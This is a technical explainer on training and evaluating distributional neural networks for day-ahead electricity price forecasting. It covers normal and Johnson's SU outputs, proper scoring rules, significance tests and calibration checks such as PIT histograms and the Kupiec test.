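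The computer processes the training days in small batches. Marcjasz and colleagues use batches of 32 days, and Brusaferri and colleagues use 64. For each batch, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Both teams use Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight. One pass through all the training days is called an epoch.

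For the normal distribution, the gradients with respect to the two parameters are

mean: (μ − y)/σ²

variance: (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

The gradient with respect to the variance is zero when σ² equals the squared error, so training moves the predicted variance towards the typical squared error for similar inputs. The gradient with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance. If the forecast misses by €20 with σ = €10, this gradient has size 0.2. With σ = €40, the same miss gives 0.0125, which is one sixteenth as large.

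This can make early errors persist. If a network at first forecasts windless winter evenings badly, it can learn to predict a large variance for them, which weakens the training signal for the mean and leaves the mean wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrates this failure on a sine curve with very little noise. After ten million updates, the network trained by likelihood still missed part of the curve and predicted a wide error band there. A network trained on squared error fitted the whole curve within 100,000 updates.

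Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss for each data point by σ^(2β), treating this factor as constant when computing gradients. The gradient with respect to the mean μ becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is ordinary likelihood training, and at β = 1 the mean is trained as it would be with squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, which would make the signal in the €20 example four times weaker instead of sixteen. The weighted loss does not measure forecast quality, so they advise monitoring training with the original likelihood.

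On 12 benchmark datasets, training with the reweighted normal loss at β = 0.5 was statistically tied with the best method for squared error on seven, compared with five for plain likelihood training. For likelihood, the reweighted loss was tied with the best on five datasets and plain training on three. A network with a Student's t output, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than the normal, was tied with the best likelihood on ten. On these data, changing the distribution family helped the likelihood more than reweighting the normal loss did.

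### How serious the problem is

Later work suggests the problem is easier to avoid than it first seemed. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) reproduced the sine failure and fixed it with a warm-up, in which the network first learns only the mean while the variance stays constant. Nix and Weigend had recommended this in 1994. A stronger penalty on the variance than on the mean also fixed the failure, without a warm-up.

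Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, compared plain likelihood training, β-NLL and two other variants on molecular, image and tabular data. They generally did not see the problem when they trained the mean until it stopped improving, although β-NLL gave slightly better means on most targets. They suspect earlier failures came from using validation likelihood to choose settings or decide when to stop training, which can end training before the mean has converged.

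Giving noisy cases less weight can also be useful. If winter evenings really are unpredictable, their errors carry less information about the mean, so using the full likelihood should give a more precise estimate, as Sluijterman and colleagues point out. *Halo* (2026) provides evidence that learning the scale along with the location improves point forecasts. The weighting does harm when the predicted variance reflects a poor fit instead of real noise. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) treats this as a current problem in data where some target values are rare, as price spikes are. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, includes β-NLL among its standard comparison methods.

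Electricity forecasters have used the plain likelihood, and they use validation loss to decide when to stop training, which Jordahn and colleagues suspect is harmful. The damage to the mean still seems small. Marcjasz and colleagues found that their combined normal networks had a root mean squared error only about 2% higher than their combined point-forecasting networks.

### What changes with JSU

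The JSU loss treats extreme prices differently from the normal loss. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the location for a normal distribution and a symmetric JSU with δ = 1.5, both with variance 1.

| Price's distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Normal | JSU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Under the normal distribution, the gradient of the loss with respect to the location grows in proportion to the error, and the network can reduce it only by predicting a larger variance. Under JSU, the gradient peaks and then declines as the error grows, so a single price spike does not shift the location far even if the scale stays the same. This is useful when the spike is a rare event but unhelpful at the start of training, when prices may look extreme only because the location is still wrong.

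The other three parameters make the early stage harder. The table shows the gradient with respect to each raw output for a single price, in a network that uses the transformations of Brusaferri and colleagues and whose raw outputs are all zero. It compares an unstandardised price of €120 with a standardised price of 2, which is two standard deviations above the mean.

| Raw output | Price of €120 | Standardised price of 2 |
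|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Scale | 32 | 3.7 |
| Skew | 15 | 2.6 |
| Tail weight | 104 | 2.9 |

Without standardised prices, the network has to move the centre of the distribution by €120, but the location has the smallest gradient of the four parameters. The largest gradient is for the tail weight, and it makes the tails heavier. Adam evens out the step sizes within the parameter layer, but the hidden layers receive the combined gradient from all four outputs, which the tail weight dominates. With standardised prices, the four gradients are about the same size. Standardising the prices, or starting the location and scale at sensible values in euros, therefore matters more for JSU than one would expect from how similar the two networks are.

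The parameters can also compensate for one another throughout training. For example, the two JSU distributions that matched the 18:00 forecast, with δ = 1.5 and δ = 1, are hard to tell apart. If the first were the true distribution, its loss would be only about 0.03 lower per price on average, while the difference for a single price typically varies by about 0.2. Distinguishing them with reasonable confidence would take around 200 prices from similar conditions, but a four-year training set may contain only a few dozen evenings that resemble a given tense one.

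When the errors are close to normal, changes in one parameter of Johnson's SU distribution can almost perfectly compensate for changes in another. The forecast hardly changes if δ and λ grow together, or if γ and ξ do. The loss is then nearly flat in these directions, so small random differences in training determine where the parameters end up. This does not harm the forecast, but large day-to-day changes in the fitted γ or δ may mean little.

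Other families with linked parameters have similar problems. *WTNN* (2025) describes networks that output the two parameters of a Weibull distribution, a common model for survival times. It finds that the likelihood is exponentially sensitive to how the two parameters combine. Batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values inside the network for each batch, made the results much more stable. Ciarreta and colleagues had to drop several candidate distributions from their GAMLSS study of Spanish prices because the fitting did not converge, but JSU was among those they kept.

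The learning rates that Brusaferri and colleagues selected give a rough indication of whether JSU is harder to train than the normal, because a loss that easily makes training unstable usually needs a smaller rate. Across Germany and six Italian price zones, the selected rate was smaller for JSU in three markets, the same in three and larger in Sicily. JSU may need more care, but these results do not show that it is consistently harder to train once the data are standardised and δ has a floor.

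### Penalties and early stopping

Marcjasz and colleagues held out 20% of the days for validation, which left about 1,165 days, or 28,000 prices, for training. One of their JSU networks had more than 540,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone. A network that large can nearly memorise its training prices, which increases the likelihood it is trained to maximise. If μ equals a training price exactly, the loss for that price falls without limit as σ shrinks to zero.

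Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that, for an idealised, fully flexible normal model, the unpenalised negative log-likelihood has no finite minimum. Penalising only the mean or only the variance does not solve this, so both need a penalty. If the penalty on the mean is too strong, however, the model flattens the mean and attributes nearly all variation to noise.

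The two penalties need not be equal. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that the right penalty depends on how smoothly each parameter changes with the inputs, which may differ a lot between the mean and the variance. The same argument applies to JSU, where the median price may depend on dozens of inputs while the tail weight depends on only a few.

Marcjasz and colleagues therefore allow a separate L1 penalty for each distribution parameter. An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. A strong penalty on the weights that produce δ keeps the heaviness of the tails nearly the same every day, while the location and scale still respond to the weather and demand forecasts. If all the weights that produce γ and δ become zero, each hour's distribution has a fixed shape that the network only shifts and stretches.

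Their search rarely chose penalties on the network weights and almost never chose dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training, so Brusaferri and colleagues left out both. The main protection against overfitting is early stopping, which ends training when the loss on the validation days has not improved for 50 epochs. *Trading on short-term path forecasts of intraday electricity prices. Part II* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2023) then restores the weights from the best epoch. It uses a JSU network for prices in the market that follows the day-ahead auction.

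This may explain why the networks work without the penalties that the theory of Wong-Toi and colleagues requires. The theory describes the lowest point of the loss, and early stopping ends training long before the network reaches it. But early stopping depends on the validation days being a good indication of how well the network will forecast. Marcjasz and colleagues choose these days at random from the whole four-year window, so most lie between two training days from the same market conditions. They can show whether the network has memorised prices, but they are a weak test of how well it will forecast when the market changes.

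Daily retraining solves part of that problem. Each day, the forecaster drops the oldest day from the window, adds the newest and trains the network again. Marcjasz and colleagues forecast two years this way, which required 736 trainings for each set of hyperparameters (settings that training does not change, such as the number of units and the learning rate).

### The search for hyperparameters

Marcjasz and colleagues chose the hyperparameters once, before the forecasting period began, using the final year of the initial data as a test. Results from a single training were too erratic to compare settings, and retraining every day would have taken too long, so each trial trained 13 networks, each of which forecast the next 28 days. Each run had 2,048 trials, and they made four independent runs for each distribution, or about 106,000 trained networks per distribution. The JSU search had a larger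 space to cover with the same number of trials, since it had four penalties to set instead of two.

A single search run takes weeks even on multi-core servers, according to *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024), which reused the German settings for Spain instead of searching again. Lipiecki and Weron later made the search lighter by using 500 trials per run, smaller networks and a fixed set of inputs. They also switched to AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, and cut the learning rate to a tenth whenever the validation loss stalled for 15 epochs.

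| | Marcjasz and colleagues | Brusaferri and colleagues | Lipiecki and Weron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | four runs of 2,048 trials, once | grid of 28 combinations, once per market | four runs of 500 trials, every year |
| Units per hidden layer | 16 to 1,024 | 64 to 960 | 16 to 512 |
| Choice of inputs | part of the search | fixed | fixed |
| Separate L1 penalties | part of the search | none | part of the search |
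| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | AdamW |
| Maximum epochs | 1,500 | 800 | 1,000 |

Lipiecki and Weron report comparable accuracy with less computation. They still ran 10,000 trials per market, compared with 8,192 for each distribution family in the original study, because they repeated the search for each of five test years. Repeating the search means the settings can adapt to the market, which changed a great deal between 2021 and 2025. Because they changed several things at once, their results do not show whether using Johnson's original parameters made training easier.

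They report 1,000 trials for the earlier study, but the preprint gives 2,048. The difference may not matter much, since Marcjasz and colleagues found that most runs stopped improving after about 1,000 trials.

### Recognising a failed network

The most common failure is a collapsed scale, where the forecasts are much too narrow. The training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. For a network with a normal output distribution and the correct mean, predicting half the correct standard deviation raises the expected loss by 0.81, and predicting a tenth raises it by 47, while predicting double raises it by only 0.32. Jordahn and colleagues found that without a correction on held-out data, the variances of their networks shrank to almost zero, although the networks often still ranked cases correctly from most to least certain.

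The loss is a weaker warning sign of collapse for the JSU than for the normal distribution. A price ten standard deviations from the centre adds 50 to the normal loss but only about 11 to the loss of the JSU with δ = 1.5. The floor on λ does not prevent a collapse, because the distribution also narrows when δ grows and λ does not. The widths of the 50% and 90% intervals, and how often new prices fall inside them, are therefore a better check than λ.

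Exploding tails are even harder to see in the loss, since they take little probability away from the prices that usually occur. The median and the 50% interval can still look reasonable. The ratio of the 99% interval's width to the 50% interval's width is a better check, since it rises from 9.0 at δ = 1 to 48 at δ = 0.5. With a floor of 1, a δ that stays very close to 1 for many hours is a warning sign, because it means the floor is preventing still heavier tails.

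Finally, separate runs may give different results. The four searches by Marcjasz and colleagues found settings whose errors were within 2% of each other on the data used for the search, but differed by up to 10% on later data. The settings had little in common. One JSU network had 565 and 962 units in its hidden layers, and another had 940 and 58. The loss during the search did not show which settings would do best. Even with identical settings, Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron got different results from different random starting weights, so they trained five networks and averaged their quantiles.

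Comparing the quantiles from several runs for the same hour helps show where their forecasts differ. If the medians are similar but the 1% and 99% quantiles are not, the data probably contain too little information about the tails. If the medians differ as well, the runs have learned different relationships between the inputs and the price.

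## Scoring a predictive distribution

The training loss of a distributional network can also evaluate its forecasts on new days. This loss is a scoring rule, a function S(F, y) that assigns a number to a predictive distribution F and an outcome y. Forecasters compare methods by their average scores over the same days. Lower scores are better in most recent work, but *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats higher scores as better, so its formulas have the opposite signs.

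### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's price follows the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if reporting G gives the lowest expected score the forecaster can achieve:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, when Y is drawn from G.

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecast F attains the best expected score only when it equals the true distribution G. Squared error of the forecast mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the correct mean has the same expected score. A normal distribution and a JSU distribution with the same mean therefore receive the same score.

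The log score, −ln f(y), where f is the density of the forecast, is strictly proper. To prove it, let g be the density of G. The expected cost of reporting F instead of G is

E[−ln f(Y)] − E[−ln g(Y)] = −E[ln(f(Y)/g(Y))].

For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = f(Y)/g(Y) shows that the penalty is at least 1 − E[f(Y)/g(Y)]. This expectation is the integral of f over the values where g is positive, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty is never negative. It is zero only if f and g agree, apart from differences on a set of probability zero.

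This difference in expected score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). One example is the gap of about 0.03 per price between the two JSU fits to the 18:00 forecast, with δ = 1.5 and δ = 1.

### How forecasters can game improper measures

Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could issue an interval from −€500 to €4,000 on nine days out of ten and one from −€500 to −€499 on the tenth, which would give coverage very close to 90% but no information about the price. Average width alone is even easier to game, since an interval of zero width always scores best.

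Some improper measures, such as the linear score, look more reasonable. The linear score is the predictive density at the outcome, without the logarithm, and higher values are better. A forecaster who believes the outcome follows a standard normal distribution expects a score of 0.28 from reporting that distribution, but almost 0.40 from reporting a very narrow spike at zero.

Gneiting and Raftery showed the effect on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. They centred a normal distribution on the mean of five weather-model runs and set its standard deviation to r times the spread of the runs. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread, so r should be above 1. The linear score, which is improper, was best at r = 0.05, which is almost a point forecast. The probability that the forecast assigned to values within one millibar of the outcome, also an improper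 score, was best at r = 0.02. Two proper scores, the CRPS and the log score, were best at r = 1.62 and r = 2.41.

Rescaling a proper score into a skill score, which expresses a method's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction, generally makes it improper. For yes-or-no events, however, the advantage from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### CRPS, pinball loss and interval score

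The continuous ranked probability score compares the whole distribution function with the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the price turned out to be x or less and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the integrand is the squared error of the forecast probability that the price would not exceed x. An equivalent formula is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

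where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance from the outcome. The second is a deduction for spread, without which a point forecast would always be best. For a point forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error, and it is always in the units of the outcome, here euros per megawatt-hour. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, which include both the normal and the JSU.

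The pinball loss scores a single quantile. If q is the forecast quantile at level p, the loss is

p(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y < q.

The 18:00 forecast had a 95% quantile of €190. A price of €120 gives a pinball loss of 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, and a price of €300 gives 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. With this asymmetry, reporting the true quantile minimizes the expected loss. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

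The interval score, or Winkler score, applies to a central prediction interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α:

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,

(u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u,

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each euro by which the price misses the interval adds as much to the score as 20 euros of extra width. The interval from €90 to €190 scores 100 if the price is €120 and 100 + 20 × 110 = 2,300 if it is €300. The score also equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends.

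A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows why forecasters need such a score even when they check both coverage and width. Each new value in the simulation is normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the previous value. Gneiting and Raftery issued three kinds of 95% interval, 100,000 times each.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
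| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Interval designed to minimise average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third interval looks best on coverage and width, but it shrinks to a single point when the outcome is most uncertain, because those outcomes would need the widest intervals. An electricity forecaster could do the same on windless January evenings. The interval score penalizes this because the misses on those evenings are large.

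### Computing the CRPS for each family

For a normal distribution, with z = (y − μ)/σ and φ the standard normal density, the CRPS is

σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

For the JSU, electricity forecasters usually approximate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Lipiecki and Weron calculate quantiles on a dense, evenly spaced grid of levels, average their pinball losses and multiply by 2. Brusaferri and colleagues draw 10,000 values from each forecast and estimate its quantiles from them. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased estimate that uses sampled values directly, without quantiles. It equals the average distance between the sampled values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of different sampled values. One can also numerically integrate the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function F and the step function that rises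 from 0 to 1 at the outcome.

An exact formula is also possible, because the JSU is built from exponentials of a normal variable. With u = (y − ξ)/λ, z = γ + δ asinh(u) and g = γ/δ, the two expectations in the second CRPS formula give

CRPS = λ{u(2Φ(z) − 1) + e^(1/(2δ²)) [e^g Φ(z + 1/δ) − e^(−g) Φ(z − 1/δ) + e^(−g) − 2 cosh(g) Φ(1/(δ√2))]}.

It needs only the standard normal distribution function, so it is fast enough to use as a training loss.

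### One ordinary price and one extreme price

The table compares two forecasts for 18:00, the JSU with δ = 1.5 from the earlier example and a normal distribution with the same mean (about €127.5) and standard deviation (about €34).

| Price | Log score, normal | Log score, JSU | CRPS, normal | CRPS, JSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €120 | 4.47 | 4.14 | 8.60 | 6.21 |
| €300 | 17.3 | 9.6 | 153.3 | 155.9 |

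At €120 the JSU scores better on both measures because it puts more probability near that price. At €300 the normal has a much worse log score but a slightly better CRPS. A price this high had a probability of about one in five million under the normal forecast and one in 330 under the JSU.

For a price far above the forecast, the normal has a lower CRPS than the JSU because its deduction for spread is larger. E|X − y| is then close to the distance between the price and the mean, which is almost the same for both distributions. The deduction is €19.2 for the normal and €17.0 for the JSU, whose probability is more concentrated around the centre. When a price is far outside the forecast, the CRPS hardly depends on whether the forecast gave it a low probability or almost none.

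As in training, the log score penalises the normal far more than the JSU for an extreme price, whereas the CRPS of any forecast grows only in proportion to the price's distance from the centre. If the price had been €583.40, the German maximum for 2025, the log scores would have been 94 for the normal and 15 for the JSU. That evening would raise the normal forecaster's average log score over a year of 18:00 forecasts by about 0.25.

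The two scores differ in the same way on average. If the JSU were the true distribution, using the normal instead would raise the expected log score by about 0.21 and the expected CRPS by about €0.6, or 3%. Prices above €300 would account for roughly a quarter of the increase in the log score, but would slightly reduce the increase in the CRPS because the normal has the lower CRPS at those prices.

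Neither score is right for every purpose. A risk manager who needs to know how likely a €300 price is would learn little from the CRPS, but a log score comparison may depend on a few hours. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Propriety guarantees only that neither forecaster can beat the true distribution on average.

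The log score also uses only the density at the exact outcome, so if the price is €150, a forecast gets no credit for having put high probability on €145. The CRPS does give credit for such near misses. When outcomes repeat exact values, the log score can also encourage forecasters to place artificially high densities on the values they expect to recur, as it did in a 2005 forecasting competition described by Gneiting and Raftery. An electricity forecaster could do this by putting a very narrow spike at €0 or at the price floor. Scores based on the distribution function do not have this problem.

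### Splitting the mean CRPS

A mean CRPS does not show whether a method did badly because its probabilities were wrong or because it could not tell calm days from tense ones. To separate the two, an analyst compares the original forecasts with two alternatives. One replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that actually follows forecasts of that kind, which is a recalibrated forecast. The other uses the overall distribution of outcomes every time. The mean CRPS then splits as

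mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the fixed forecast, and uncertainty is the score of the fixed forecast.

The earlier simulation with an informed and an uninformed forecaster illustrates this. The table adds an overconfident forecaster who also sees μ but reports half the correct standard deviation. The values are theoretical averages.

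| Forecaster | 90% width | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3.29 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Uninformed | 4.65 | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Overconfident | 1.64 | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 |

The overconfident forecaster's 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes, but its mean CRPS is still far better than the uninformed forecaster's. Knowing μ improves this score much more than reporting the right width does. Discrimination also differs from sharpness. The overconfident forecaster's intervals are half as wide as the informed forecaster's, but the two have the same discrimination because they know the same amount about the outcome.

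The correct recalibrated distribution is unknown for real prices, so the analyst has to estimate it. One method is isotonic distributional regression, which *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* uses to turn point forecasts into distributions. This regression minimises the CRPS under the constraint that higher forecasts lead to higher outcome distributions. If the recalibration fits noise in the test data, it inflates the estimates of miscalibration and discrimination by the same amount.

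### The missing factor of two

Many electricity price papers average the pinball loss over 99 percentiles and call the result the CRPS. Lipiecki and Weron warn that this is half the true value because it omits a factor of 2, and they report the full value. In *Postprocessing of point predictions*, an earlier paper with Bartosz Uniejewski, they give the correct formula but note in a footnote that their results omit the factor.

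The omission does not affect rankings within a paper, but it can badly mislead anyone comparing papers. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* reports "CRPS" values of 5.395, 13.375 and 5.265 for a JSU network in Germany in 2021, 2022 and 2023. These average 8.0, but the true average is 16.0. Lipiecki and Weron report 10.70 for their JSU network over 2021 to 2025, which is worse than the uncorrected average but better than the corrected one. Even the corrected figures do not show which network is better, because the test periods differ.

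Comparing a reported CRPS with the mean absolute error of the median is a quick way to check whether the CRPS is missing its factor of two. For correct normal forecasts, the mean CRPS is 0.71 times this error, and other distributions usually give a similar ratio. In Lipiecki and Weron's German results for the JSU network, the ratio is 10.70/14.58, or 0.73. A ratio near 0.36 suggests that the factor is missing. Marcjasz and colleagues reported a CRPS of 1.304 for one combination of their JSU networks, and a similar combination had a mean absolute error of 3.56, a ratio of 0.37. The true CRPS was therefore about €2.61.

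The choice of quantiles also affects the estimate of the CRPS. For correct normal forecasts, doubling the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles overestimates the CRPS by about 1%. Doubling the average over nine deciles overestimates it by about 9%, because the deciles leave out the outermost quantiles, where losses are smaller. Brusaferri and colleagues correctly label their results pinball loss, but they average over deciles, so their figures are not directly comparable with averages over percentiles.

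### Could the difference be chance?

A lower average score may reflect luck on a few days. The Diebold–Mariano test starts from the difference in loss between methods A and B on each day d:

Δ_d = L_A,d − L_B,d.

In the multivariate version, each daily loss combines all 24 hours, so one test covers the whole day. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero, and the test statistic is

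DM = √N × (mean of Δ_d) / (standard deviation of Δ_d),

where N is the number of days. If the null hypothesis is true and N is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A large positive value means that A has the higher loss, so B is better. The explanation in Brusaferri and colleagues states this the wrong way round for their formula.

For example, suppose the daily differences over 554 days have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 1. The statistic is 2.35, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.009. A mean of 0.05 would give a statistic of 1.18 and a p-value of 0.12, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

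The simple formula assumes that the differences on successive days are uncorrelated. But if one method handles price spikes better, it may outperform the other several days in a row during a volatile week. If the correlation between successive days is 0.3 and declines geometrically over longer gaps, allowing for it lowers the statistic from 2.35 to 1.73 and raises the p-value to about 0.04.

The test of conditional predictive ability, which Giacomini and White introduced in 2006, asks whether information from the day before helps predict which method will do better. In its electricity version, the analyst runs a regression such as

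Δ_d = a + bΔ_(d−1) + error

and tests whether a and b are both zero. Suppose a JSU network does better in volatile weeks and a normal network does better in calm ones, so that their average scores are equal. The Diebold–Mariano test would usually find no difference. The conditional test could find one, because yesterday's result helps predict today's, and a forecaster could use that to switch between the networks. A rejection therefore does not always mean that one method is better on average. Lipiecki and Weron use a one-sided version whose alternative is that the new model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark.

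Both tests take the forecasts as given, so they do not measure how retraining the networks would change the scores. When *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* reran the JSU networks of Marcjasz and colleagues with the same code and hyperparameters, the halved CRPS rose from 1.304 to 1.342. A limited simulation suggested that random variation in training could explain a difference of about 0.01. The paper attributes the rest to the input data, because the wind and solar forecasts now available for 2015 to 2017 differ from those in the original study.

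## Checking calibration and measuring sharpness

A score combines calibration with everything else that makes a forecast good, so an analyst has to check separately whether the probabilities are right. A sensible order is to plot all the outcomes, count how many fall inside prediction intervals at several levels, examine each tail alone, and then repeat the counts within groups of similar days.

### The PIT histogram

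The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is F(y), the probability the forecast gave to values of y or less. Under the JSU forecast for 18:00 with δ = 1.5, a price of €120 has a PIT of 0.50 and a price of €200 has a PIT of 0.96. If the price follows F, the PIT is below p exactly when the price is below the quantile at level p, which happens with probability p. The PITs of correct forecasts are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of each distribution. An analyst can pool PITs from calm and tense days and compare a normal network with a JSU network on the same scale.

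PIT values are usually shown in a histogram, and Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. Some forecasts, such as those that average the quantiles of several networks, have no formula for F. For these, the share of the forecast's 99 percentiles that lie below the price is a good approximation to the PIT. Weather forecasters do much the same with ensembles (sets of simulated outcomes) by recording where the observation ranks among the members. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) uses histograms of these ranks to compare two wind-speed ensembles.

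The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecast. The table shows the percentage of PITs in different parts of a ten-bin histogram when the outcomes are normal and the forecast is a normal distribution with one error.

| Error in the forecast | Lowest bin | Middle two bins | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 | flat |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 26 | 10 | 26 | U |
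| Twice the correct standard deviation | 0.5 | 39 | 0.5 | hump |
| Centre half a standard deviation too low | 4 | 18 | 22 | rising |

If the forecasts' centre is too high, the histogram slopes down. A U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, but a bias that changes direction can also cause it. If the centre is one standard deviation too high on half the days and one too low on the others, the two outer bins each hold 20% of the PITs even though every forecast has the correct width. Widening the forecasts would flatten the histogram without correcting the bias.

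Even a calibrated forecast produces a somewhat uneven PIT histogram by chance. The German test period used by Brusaferri and colleagues covers 554 days, from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2020. For one hour of the day, each of ten bins should hold about 55 PITs, and counts from 42 to 69 are not unusual. Pooling all 24 hours gives 13,296 PITs and a much smoother histogram, but an unexpected value at 18:00 often comes with another at 19:00, so the pooled histogram is less certain than its sample size suggests.

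Kocsis and Baran also report a reliability index, which sums the absolute differences between each bin's share of the PITs and the share expected from a calibrated forecast. The index is 0.64 for the forecast with half the correct standard deviation. With 554 PITs and ten bins, even a perfect forecaster would average about 0.10, so small differences in the index are weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

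### Coverage and the Kupiec test

The 90% interval contains the outcome when the PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the PIT histogram already shows coverage. Calculating the share of outcomes inside the interval gives a number to test against 90%. The analyst should do this at several levels, because a normal distribution and a JSU with the same variance can have nearly equal 90% intervals but very different 50% and 99% intervals. Brusaferri and colleagues report coverage at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which does not check calibration within the outer tenth of the distribution on either side.

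The standard test in electricity forecasting comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Let N be the number of days, x the number of misses (outcomes outside the interval), and α the nominal miss rate, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The test statistic is

LR = −2 ln [ (1 − α)^(N−x) α^x / ((1 − x/N)^(N−x) (x/N)^x) ].

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence of hits and misses if the true miss rate is α and the days are independent. The denominator is the same probability with the observed miss rate x/N in place of α. If α is correct, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Brusaferri and colleagues omit the "−2 ln" from their formula, but the comparison with 3.84 is not valid without it.

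Calibrated 90% intervals would miss an average of 55.4 out of 554 days. The test accepts 43 to 69 misses, which corresponds to coverage between 92.2% and 87.5%. The statistic is 3.47 for 69 misses, which passes, and 3.98 for 70, which fails. At the lower end, 42 misses just fails, although the simpler normal approximation accepts it. A forecaster whose intervals cover 88% of outcomes would pass about two times in three.

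Marcjasz and colleagues run the test separately for each hour of the day and count how many of the 24 hours pass. At the 5% level, even a perfectly calibrated model would fail about one of the 24 tests on average, so 23 passes are not evidence of worse calibration than 24.

### Each tail separately

The Kupiec test counts misses on both sides of the interval together. Suppose 45 of 55 misses are above the 90% interval and 10 are below it. The total is almost exactly right, but a trader who relies on the upper end would face about 60% more misses there than expected.

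Testing each end of the 90% interval as a separate quantile forecast solves this. About 28 prices should lie above the 95% quantile and about 28 below the 5% quantile, and with α = 0.05 the test accepts between 19 and 38 on each side. The forecast fails at both ends, with 45 prices above the interval and 10 below.

Further out in the tail, too few prices exceed the forecast quantile to test calibration well. Only 5.5 of 554 prices should exceed the 99% quantile, and the test is passed with anything from 2 to 10. If the true rate were 1.5%, the test would detect the error only about one time in five, and even at 2% it would fail to detect it nearly half the time. Passing at the 99% level over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is correct in the tail, where the normal and JSU forecasts differ most.

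### Coverage within subgroups

Interval forecasts can have correct coverage overall while covering too many prices in some periods and too few in others. Suppose half the days are calm and half are volatile, and price errors are normal with a standard deviation of €10 on calm days and €20 on volatile days. A forecaster who always issues a 90% interval of €26 either side of the correct centre covers 99% of prices on calm days and 81% on volatile days, which averages to 90%. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised earlier work for testing only overall coverage even when the size of the errors clearly changed over time.

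An analyst should repeat the coverage counts by hour, season, and predicted interval width. The last grouping tests whether the intervals widen by the right amount when prices are harder to predict. If the narrowest third of the network's 90% intervals cover 80% of prices and the widest third cover 97%, the widths differ too much between calm and tense days.

The groups must depend only on information available before the auction. If an analyst selects the days when the price turned out to be above €300, even perfect forecasts will look much too low, because those are the days when the price was unexpectedly high.

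Comparing the predicted spread with the spread of the raw outcomes in a group is also a mistake, because even a perfect forecaster can fail this comparison (Gneiting and Resin, 2021, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*). In the simulation from the first section, the informed forecaster's distributions all have a standard deviation of 1, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.41 because the centres of those distributions also vary. Coverage and PITs avoid this problem because they compare each outcome with its own forecast.

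The Kupiec test is weaker for smaller groups. With 138 days, a quarter of the German test period, it accepts any coverage between about 85% and 94% for a 90% interval.
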